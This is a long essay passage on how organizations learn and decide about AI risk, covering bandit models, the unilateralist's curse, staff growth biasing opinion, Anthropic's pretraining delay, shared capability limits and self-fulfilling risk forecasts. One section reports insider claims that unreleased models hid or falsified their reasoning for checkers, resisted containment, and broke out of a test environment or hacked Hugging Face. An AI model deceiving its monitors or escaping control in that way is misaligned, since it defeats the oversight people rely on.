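Gittins's rule assumes that exploring means giving up payoffs along the way. But before a single large decision, such as whether to release a system, research may sacrifice little compared with the losses from a mistake. A short horizon is then a reason to choose studies that will finish in time, not to do less research. A ten-year study can't inform a decision two years away unless people postpone the decision.

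### Deciding while still divided

Sparse links preserve diversity by delaying the exchange of results. Once no rounds remain, the delay has no further benefit, and the group should combine all its members' evidence.

A majority vote discards much of that evidence. Suppose five organizations start at even odds that a system is safe and run independent tests. Three get results that double the odds that it is safe, and two get results that divide the odds by four. A vote would find the system safe, three to two. Combining the results multiplies the odds by 2³/4², or 1/2, which gives a 33% chance that it is safe. The organizations must count shared evidence, such as the quiet releases they will all have seen, only once.

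The group must also compare how bad the two mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous system would be nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, the group should release the system only if it is at least 90% confident of safety. Suppose half the members put the chance of safety at 99% and half at 70%. With equal weight, the average is 84.5%, so the group should withhold the system even though every member thinks it is probably safe. If the members thought withholding a safe system was the worse mistake, they should release it. People who disagree about the danger often also disagree about how bad each mistake would be, and combining test results won't settle that.

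A group that knows its deadline can work separately at first and compare findings near the end, much as the pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment began exchanging visits halfway through. If the deadline could come at any time, the group should compare findings regularly.

### When the arms change

In the bandit model, a pull in round 1 is as informative as one in round 1,900, because B's success rate never changes. But each generation of AI systems may have different abilities and faults, so older evidence loses value.

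Suppose a test multiplies the odds that a company's systems are safe by ten, which raises an undecided person's credence from 50% to 91%. Suppose also that each new generation of systems brings a 20% chance that the result stops being informative. Her credence should then fall to 83% after one generation, 63% after five and 54% after ten. At one generation every four months, five generations take 20 months. A result that takes that long to travel around a sparse network is mostly out of date when it arrives.

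Some disagreement is also worth keeping when success rates can change. If they are fixed, a group can stop testing B once it has good evidence that B is worse. If they change, B may later become the better arm, and nobody will notice unless somebody is still trying it.

In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023) model this problem as a network in which agents learn quickly through strong links and slowly through weak ones. When the environment changes fast enough, a network with only strong links does little better in the long run than choosing at random. The best networks have one large, strongly connected group and enough smaller communities, weakly linked to it, that make different choices.

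This supports lasting rather than transient diversity, and some separation between groups, but slow links can also reduce the benefit of diversity. Suppose that A always earns 50, while B earns 60 in good periods and 40 in bad ones, with a 10% chance each round of switching between the two. If ten groups all move to A in a bad period and never try B again, each will earn 50 from then on. If one group stays with B and the other nine use its report from the previous round to choose between A and B, the average across all ten rises to 53.6. If the reports take five rounds to arrive, the average is only 51.5.

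Slow communication therefore has a drawback even here. Acemoglu and colleagues find it useful because their agents choose for themselves, and agents in close contact soon find the best current action and all take it. In the example, one group stays with B whatever it hears, as an organization might if a funder paid it to. Because that group keeps exploring without slow communication, faster reports are better.

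The network they recommend has a well-connected majority and a few small dissenting groups that can still communicate with it, rather than two camps that share little. It works only if the dissenters can keep trying an unpopular option without endangering everyone. Most safety research meets that condition, but frontier releases might not.

Another economic model suggests that dissenters are more useful if their evidence is of a different kind. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak study agents who track a changing state using their own observations and their neighbors' past estimates. Learning comes close to the best possible only if the neighbors' observations are both independent and different enough in kind. Otherwise, agents struggle to separate news about the current state from the old information that all the estimates share. An optimist who studies products in use and a pessimist who studies failures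 in the laboratory could help each other by exchanging estimates.

### How fast AI is changing

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain of METR calculated that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

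AI as a whole isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all its progress came from later stages of training. The post also mentions a concern that the graph's shape could be a measurement artifact, since OpenAI had little text to test on. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing power at nearly the same time. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and may not last.

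Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability have not shown the same break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs. One of the broader measures is an index from the research group Epoch AI. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Four models in turn held the top score between that September and the following April, so the top score rises more often than any one company's releases suggest.

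*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Researchers may therefore learn less from each round just as they get fewer rounds before a decision.

AI itself may be causing some of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sharing the wrong technical details about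 AI could bring the deadline closer, which communication in the bandit models never does.

Forecasts of how much time is left differ widely. Lifland and all his coauthors now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI becoming the main force shaping the future, while its skeptics gave 2450. The two milestones are different, but either could be a deadline for some decision.

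With a round every four months, there are about 3 rounds before the end of 2027, 54 before 2045 and 1,270 before 2450, the skeptics' date. At that rate, the complete network would finish before 2045 but not by the end of 2027, and the cycle of 100 agents would not finish even by 2450. With weekly rounds, the complete network might meet all three dates, while the cycle might meet only the 2450 date.

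People can choose between these networks without agreeing on a date. If the complete network is certain to have enough time, the cycle is the better choice only if its own chance of having enough time is above 99.12%. For six agents with success rates of 80% in the complete network and 90% in the cycle, that chance must be above 89%. Someone who takes the early dates at all seriously can't be that confident. If only three rounds remain, neither network will finish, and the decision will depend on how good the members' evidence is and how well they combine it.

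### Deadlines that people can move

The calculations above took the deadline as given, but slow governments can make it earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that the US Congress can take several years to act and worries that early AI policy is at least a year behind the technology. If a danger is five years away and a law takes three years to pass, researchers have only two years to produce evidence that persuades legislators.

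Developers can postpone the deadline. Pachocki proposed that they agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan noted that a limit on pretraining loss does not cover the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as writing code.

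A year's delay may add less than a year of useful time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limiting perplexity but warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could catch up quickly if the limit ended. Suppose capability normally rises by one unit a month, and developers pause for a year and then advance at twice the usual speed until they have caught up. A danger that appears at 12 units would arrive after 18 months instead of 12, but one that appears at 24 units would arrive after 24 months, the same as without the pause.

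Larsen and colleagues answer that the extra time early on can still be worthwhile, and that developers might keep the limit or lift it only gradually. A pause also keeps results about the most capable systems current, because nothing more capable replaces those systems. But if companies keep improving their methods during the pause, the first system after it may differ more from those researchers studied than an ordinary successor would.

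## What happens when organizations act on their own risk beliefs?

A pause protects people only as long as every company that could build a more capable system observes it. The bandit model doesn't have this problem, because an agent who pulls the worse arm harms only herself. An optimist who keeps testing an option everyone else has given up even helps the group.

When an optimist chooses an option in frontier AI, people who would have left it alone can suffer too. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models.

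### The most optimistic organization decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a situation in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts on her own judgment. If the step is harmful, one person who wrongly thinks it beneficial is enough to cause the harm, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that one will make this mistake. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

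One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The country had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less than the winner paid.

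Suppose, as an illustration, that building a certain AI system would be worth −1 to the world. Five organizations estimate this value with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Each builds the system if its own estimate is above zero. An organization makes this mistake if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 15.9%. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

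1 − (1 − 0.159)^5 ≈ 58%.

Only the highest estimate matters in this example, and the highest of five is on average 1.16 above the truth, which is enough to make a loss of 1 look like a small gain. This happens even though nobody is reckless, selfish or biased, and the average estimate is about right.

If the organizations average their estimates before deciding, the errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the group builds the harmful system only 1.3% of the time. The table compares this with the results under other rules, and also shows the results under each rule if the system were worth +1.

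| Rule for building | Chance of building a harmful system (−1) | Chance of building a beneficial system (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any organization may build | 58% | 99.99% |
| At least three of the five must favor it | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| The average estimate must be above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five must favor it | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows why pessimists should not just want a veto. Bostrom and colleagues regard a veto as the same curse in reverse, because it lets the most pessimistic member decide. They mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If harmful and beneficial systems were equally common, letting anyone build and letting anyone veto would each be worth 0.21 per decision on average, compared with 0.49 for averaging and 0.50 for perfect knowledge.

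The percentages depend only on how large the errors are compared with the true value, so organizations could overlook even a catastrophe worth far less than −1. If the system were worth −100 and the errors had a standard deviation of 100, at least one organization would still build it 58% of the time. Estimates of AI risk seem to contain errors on this scale, given how far apart the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups remained.

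The chance that at least one of the five organizations builds a harmful system grows each time they reconsider it. If they reconsider it in three successive years, and their errors are independent from year to year, that chance reaches 93%. Real errors would partly persist from year to year, so the true figure would be lower.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without general consent usually do more good than harm. The example supports this if most of what people want to try is beneficial. Suppose nine in ten actions are worth +1 and one in ten is worth −1. Letting anyone act is then worth 0.84 per decision, nearly as good as averaging (0.89) and much better than a veto (0.38). Most of science and business may well have a similar mix of benefits and harms. But if the harmful tenth were worth −10, and the organizations misjudged it just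 as often, letting anyone act would be worth only 0.32, while averaging would still be worth 0.88. A good record of acting alone in other fields is therefore weak evidence that it is safe where one mistake could be ruinous.

### Being cautious without talking

Organizations can reduce the curse without sharing anything. Experienced bidders bid less than they think an item is worth, because they know that if they win, everyone else's estimate was lower. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an organization that favors building should similarly ask what it would believe if every other organization able to build had looked at the question and decided against it.

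In practice this means requiring a larger apparent benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of initiatives vary around zero as much as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. If each organization in the five-organization example builds only when its estimate is above 1, the chance that at least one builds the harmful system falls from 58% to 11%, and the chance that at least one builds the beneficial system is still 97%.

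Using the higher threshold would suit organizations that want to stay separate, but it only works if all of them use it. If four do and one keeps its threshold at zero, the chance that the harmful system gets built is 23%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity" for anyone acting for the common good in such a situation. Each person should become less likely to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They apply the same principle to vetoes.

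They also considered having all parties share data and arguments until they agree, but saw several difficulties. The parties may not know who the others are, and the information itself may be dangerous to spread. People who know the same facts can also keep disagreeing, as the Forecasting Research Institute's groups still did after eight weeks.

### When organizations make the same mistakes

The 1.3% in the example depends on the organizations' errors being independent. Averaging can't remove an error they all share. Suppose all five organizations have part of their error in common, because they trained on the same literature or rely on the same misleading test, and the rest of each organization's error is independent.

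| Share of the error variance that is common | Any organization may build | The average must be above zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1.3% |
| Half | 41% | 9.8% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

These are the chances of building the harmful system. In the bottom row, the five organizations always agree, so their chance is the same as a single organization's. Adding more organizations hardly helps if they share their mistakes. If half the variance in their errors is shared, even a hundred organizations that averaged their estimates would build the harmful system 8% of the time.

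AI organizations' risk estimates probably share much of their error, because the organizations hire from each other, publish results on the same benchmarks and have seen the same releases pass without incident. Keeping optimists and pessimists apart could make their errors more independent, which would make pooling their estimates more valuable. But independent errors also increase the danger if each organization can act alone, because at least one is then more likely to be far too optimistic. In the table, going from fully shared to fully independent errors cuts the risk by more than nine tenths if the organizations average their estimates and decide jointly, but more than triples it if each acts on its own estimate.

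### Builders grow

Agents in the bandit model also remain equal in size and influence whichever arm they pull. In AI, however, an organization that builds frontier systems can sell them and use the money to hire people, buy computing power and build the next system. It also collects data on how people use its products, and governments want to hear from it. An organization that withholds its systems doesn't gain these advantages.

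The companies are now very large. Anthropic, which began with seven founders in 2021, has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Its first public sale of shares, in November 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that a separate private sale raised another $26 billion. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, but later fell closer to $1 trillion.

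Such growth can change the field's average opinion without anybody learning anything. Suppose 500 people work at organizations that build and put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, while another 500 work at organizations that withhold and put it at 10%. The builders double their staff every year, the others grow by 10% a year, and new employees share their employer's view. After five years the builders employ 16,000 people and the others about 800, and the average estimate has fallen from 5.5% to 1.4%. If these percentages were chances per release, someone undecided between the two estimates would have to see 32 releases that caused no catastrophe before lowering her own estimate that far. Anyone who surveyed the field at both times might think that evidence had settled the matter.

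The closest model of this process is about medicine. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that industry money can bias a whole research community without corrupting any of its members. This requires only that researchers use different methods and that the profession rewards merit.

Suppose half of the researchers in a field use a method that tends to make a certain kind of drug look good, and the other half use a method that doesn't. All of them are honest and chose their methods before any company approached them. The manufacturers fund only the researchers whose method suits their products, and the money lets those researchers publish twice as much. If universities hire in proportion to publications, and students learn their teachers' methods, the favored method's share grows from 50% to 67% in one academic generation, then to 80% and 89% in the next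 two.

Drugs for irregular heartbeats show how serious this can be. Cardiologists once disagreed about how to judge such drugs, and some accepted a fall in the number of irregular beats as proxy evidence that a drug would prevent sudden death. In 1989 a large trial reported that two drugs that reduced irregular beats, encainide and flecainide, had increased deaths among the patients who took them.

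Holman and Bruner found that funding independent research to correct the bias can make it worse unless other restrictions go with it. One reason is that a neutral funder who supports productive researchers can end up supporting the favored method too. In the example, two thirds of the field's most productive researchers use it after one generation, so its users will get most of the money.

An AI company could have the same effect on safety research without asking anyone to change a conclusion. It would naturally hire people whose methods produce results it can use, such as tests and safeguards for the next product, and give them computing power and access to its best models. These researchers would then publish more than people who work on theoretical reasons why such tests might fail. Over time, a growing share of the field would study the questions that interest AI companies, regardless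 of how well those questions matched the danger.

The parallel is limited because organizations grow by building, not by being optimistic. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Many of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and people still make that move. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes one example. After nearly seven years at a philanthropic funder, where the work included investigating AI risk, Carlsmith left to help design the character of Anthropic's models. People in a growing company can therefore remain pessimistic about AI risk, as long as they have a reason to build AI anyway.

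Anthropic's safety-conscious culture may be harder to maintain as the company grows. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to do so.

### Why worried people build

All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though personal conflicts also contributed. People with different views of the danger thus ended up in different organizations, much as supporters of separation would want, but both organizations build frontier systems. In the five-organization example, the chance that at least one of them builds the harmful system rises from 50% to 58% when the number of possible builders goes from four to five.

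In that calculation, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of a step does not depend on who takes it. Amodei, one of the seven, would reject that premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the danger of AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, and that it is a mistake to see it as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the total risk lower than if it did not exist, by publishing safety methods that others could adopt and setting standards that others would have to match. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

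He says the mechanism works partly through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives his other reasons: not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, such as cures for diseases, or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

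A rough example illustrates what this defense requires. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), imagines a company that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right if it builds quickly and about 60% if a rival does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

The comparison treats AI as a race in which only the first system matters. Suppose instead that the careful company and its rival both build, and that either system could independently cause a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, compared with 60% if the careful company stays out. Building improves the odds only if it also reduces the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 40% to below 25%.

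Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If so, his case depends largely on this kind of influence. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly, which would lower the rival's risk in another way.

The bet also depends on whether the rival would go ahead. If the careful company's withdrawal gave a better than even chance that nobody built the system, withdrawing would be safer than building it with an 80% chance of a safe outcome. A company that is certain its rivals will build has no reason to consider this.

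The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought that Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues, which helped start Britain's atomic bomb project. He was right about the weapon, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. If several worried organizations each build only because they fear the others, the one that most overestimates its rivals' progress or carelessness will build first, and the others will then have a better reason to follow.

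Amodei writes that a company has more influence on others if it is ahead, but he accepts part of the main objection, which is that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so encourages other companies to run both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the standards at Anthropic's "top" are far from adequate. He adds that a company could also set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect would be weaker.

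Some people who share the founders' original fears now see Anthropic as part of the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems building more powerful ones without human involvement. A former Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September over safety spoke to the crowd.

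### Staff who disagree with their employers

So far we have assumed that each organization has a single estimate of the danger, but people within a real company have different estimates. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Mills's sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people checking them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

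Two dozen people is a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies. Mills does not name them or say what share of employees agrees with them, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But these two dozen have seen systems that outsiders haven't. An institute of pessimists that exchanges little evidence with the companies would have to form its view without the results that most alarmed these employees.

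Executives decide whether to build or withhold an AI system, and some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If so, the decision depends on the risk estimates of a few people with a large financial interest in it. A company that employs both pessimists and optimists pools their estimates only if the pessimists' estimates can change what the company does.

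OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

That last point complicates the choice between building and withholding. Some people at the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Such a model could still escape control or help its developers build a more capable successor, as the Hugging Face incident and the recent mathematical results of unreleased models suggest. Internal use could therefore preserve much of the danger while giving outsiders less evidence of the model's faults.

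### Slowing down alone

A week later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal in order to copy it, and to improve its alignment. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also

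- paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved;
- limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing;
- began moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier in the year.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

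Anthropic's training delay is a case of a builder acting on a more cautious belief despite some disadvantage to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates a much smaller effect on the danger itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, and Amodei says this smaller-scale work will let the company make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

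The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies again to each new model. The group expects that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It expects a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, to delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

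Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they measure different things. Six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead over its rivals and still change the date of a danger by only a few days. Counting days also leaves out some of the benefit. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, that model will be safer whenever it arrives.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company has given up. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone else answered that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators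 would be better placed than either commenter to judge what the company has given up.

After Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence that caution pays, since investors may have thought the delay too short to matter. But it counts a little against the idea that a public company can't afford to slow down at all.

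Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time people need. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate one. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

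### Limits for everyone

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up Pachocki's idea of common limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it exceeds human ability. They say the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

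*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the same rules for all companies because cautious ones would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI said it bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a closed test environment. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage, because a company that stopped at a limit would know that its rivals had to stop there too. They would also slow the growth of less cautious organizations relative to the rest.

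Limits like these could replace many separate decisions with one, but the outcome depends heavily on who makes it. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects endless disputes over such judgments but still prefers that approach to trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own work. The five-organization example gives some support to his view. A regulator who decided for all five companies, but judged no better than any one of them, would allow the harmful system 16% of the time instead of 58%, though it would also block a beneficial system 16% of the time. Combining the estimates of all five organizations would make both mistakes much less often, to the extent that the organizations' errors were independent.

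Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. If the limits depended on every company's consent, the company most confident in its own safeguards could refuse to sign and keep building.

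## Can beliefs about AI risk change the risk?

Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe hope that others will act on the warning and prevent it, which would make their prediction wrong. In the bandit model, a warning could never change the outcome it predicts, because the agents' beliefs have no effect on B's success rate.

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the best-known account of how beliefs can change the situations they describe. In his main example, a rumor spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors line up to withdraw their money, and within two days the withdrawals have ruined the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In the opposite case, which he called a "suicidal prophecy" and others call self-defeating, people respond to a prediction in a way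 that stops it from coming true. Neither happens in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

Merton worried most about the lessons people draw afterwards. Many white union members in the United States wanted to keep Black workers out because they saw them as strikebreakers. Excluded workers often had little choice but to take strikers' jobs, and union members then cited this as proof. Merton argued that the union members had reversed cause and effect, because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions began to admit Black workers. Until then, anyone who checked the record would have found that it matched the belief.

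### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) formalizes this problem mathematically. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a prediction, and let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes that results when people act on it. Perdomo and colleagues define two ways a prediction can be good.

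- A prediction θ* is *performatively stable* if, among all predictions, it has the smallest expected error on outcomes drawn from D(θ*). Once people have acted on it, nobody looking at the results would want to revise it.
- A prediction is *performatively optimal* if its expected error on the outcomes it brings about itself is smaller than any other prediction's error on the outcomes that one would bring about.

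A version of their coin example shows that the stable and optimal predictions can differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time if people predict 50%, and each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the true chance by 2 points. The stable prediction is 75%, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal prediction is 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

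Both definitions concern the size of the error, not whether the outcome is good. The bank may correctly forecast that a borrower will default, even though that borrower would have repaid a cheaper loan.

### When people heed a warning

Suppose, as an illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is

risk = 0.4 − 0.5b,

where b is the probability of catastrophe that society acts on. With no precautions the risk is 40%, and the more worried people are, the more precautions they take.

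| Belief society acts on | Resulting risk | How the belief looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | complacent |
| 27% | 27% | accurate |
| 40% | 20% | exaggerated |
| 60% | 10% | wildly exaggerated |

Only one belief confirms itself. Setting b equal to 0.4 − 0.5b gives b = 0.4/1.5, or about 27%. It is the stable prediction, but people who act on 40% are safer. (Precautions also have costs, which the table leaves out, so more alarm is not always better.)

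People would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not these percentages. A society avoids catastrophe 80% of the time if it acts on the 40% warning, and 65% of the time if it acts on the 10% estimate. In both cases the usual outcome is no catastrophe, and many people will then say that the optimists were right and the pessimists wrong, even though heeding the pessimists cuts the risk from 35% to 20%.

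Pessimists can avoid this by making their forecast conditional. For example, "The risk is 40% if nobody takes precautions" is true in every row of the table.

If people could measure the risk and revised their belief to match it each year, they would go from 40% to 20%, then to 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and settle near 27%. If precautions instead responded three times as strongly to alarm, so that the risk was 0.9 − 1.5b, the belief that matched the resulting risk would be 36%. But people who started at 40% would move to 30%, then 45%, 22.5%, 56% and 6%, swinging further above and below 36% each year. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeatedly refitting a prediction to the latest outcomes leads to a stable prediction if the error measure is well behaved and the outcomes are not too sensitive to the prediction. Otherwise, the prediction may never settle.

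### When alarm causes a race

Alarm can also increase the danger. Merton mentioned two nations that each believe war is inevitable and arm themselves until war becomes inevitable. Suppose that when society acts on the belief that the risk from AI is below 30%, companies develop AI slowly and the actual risk is 10%. When society acts on the belief that the risk is 30% or more, governments conclude that AI is powerful enough to determine who rules the world, each tries to get it first, and the actual risk is 50%.

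Beliefs of 10% and 50% are now both self-confirming. People who act on either one will find that they were right, and they will observe nothing to show that the other could also have come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable prediction brings about cannot refute it.

In that case, which side is right depends on how much influence each has. Suppose society acts on an average of the optimists' estimate of 10% and the pessimists' estimate of 50%, weighted by influence. If the optimists have 60% of the influence, the average is 26% and the risk is 10%. If the two sides have equal influence, the average is 30% and the risk is 50%. The pessimists would have become right by persuading more people, without anyone learning anything about AI.

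### What this does to learning

In the bandit model, B has a fixed success rate, so an agent who keeps pulling B will eventually learn it. The risk in these examples has no fixed rate because it depends on what everyone does, so each group's actions also change what the others observe.

In the first example, precautions reduce the risk. Suppose optimists who believe the risk is 10% and pessimists who believe it is 40% work in separate organizations with equal influence. Society acts on the average, 25%, and the actual risk is 27.5%. If each organization could measure the risk, the optimists would revise upward and the pessimists downward until both reached about 27%, even if they never communicated. They could still misunderstand this accurate figure. If they took it for a fixed fact about AI that precautions don't affect, a government might reasonably ask why it was paying for precautions.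 Dropping them all would raise the risk to 40%.

The two groups need to learn how the risk responds to precautions, and they can do this only by comparing results under different amounts of precaution. If they saw a 35% risk when people act on an estimate of 10%, and a 20% risk when people act on an estimate of 40%, they could work out the whole line relating the risk to the estimate. Once everyone has settled on 27%, they see only one point on that line.

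Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be rewritten as a more general bandit problem. Each belief that society might act on becomes an arm with a fixed success rate. But there is only one society, so it cannot act on a 10% risk estimate and a 40% estimate at the same time and compare the outcomes, as two organizations could when testing two drugs.

### The pandemic forecasts of 2020

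The best-studied recent case is a forecast of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections of how many people in Britain would need intensive care under various policies. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that the team's model changed the course of the pandemic it described.

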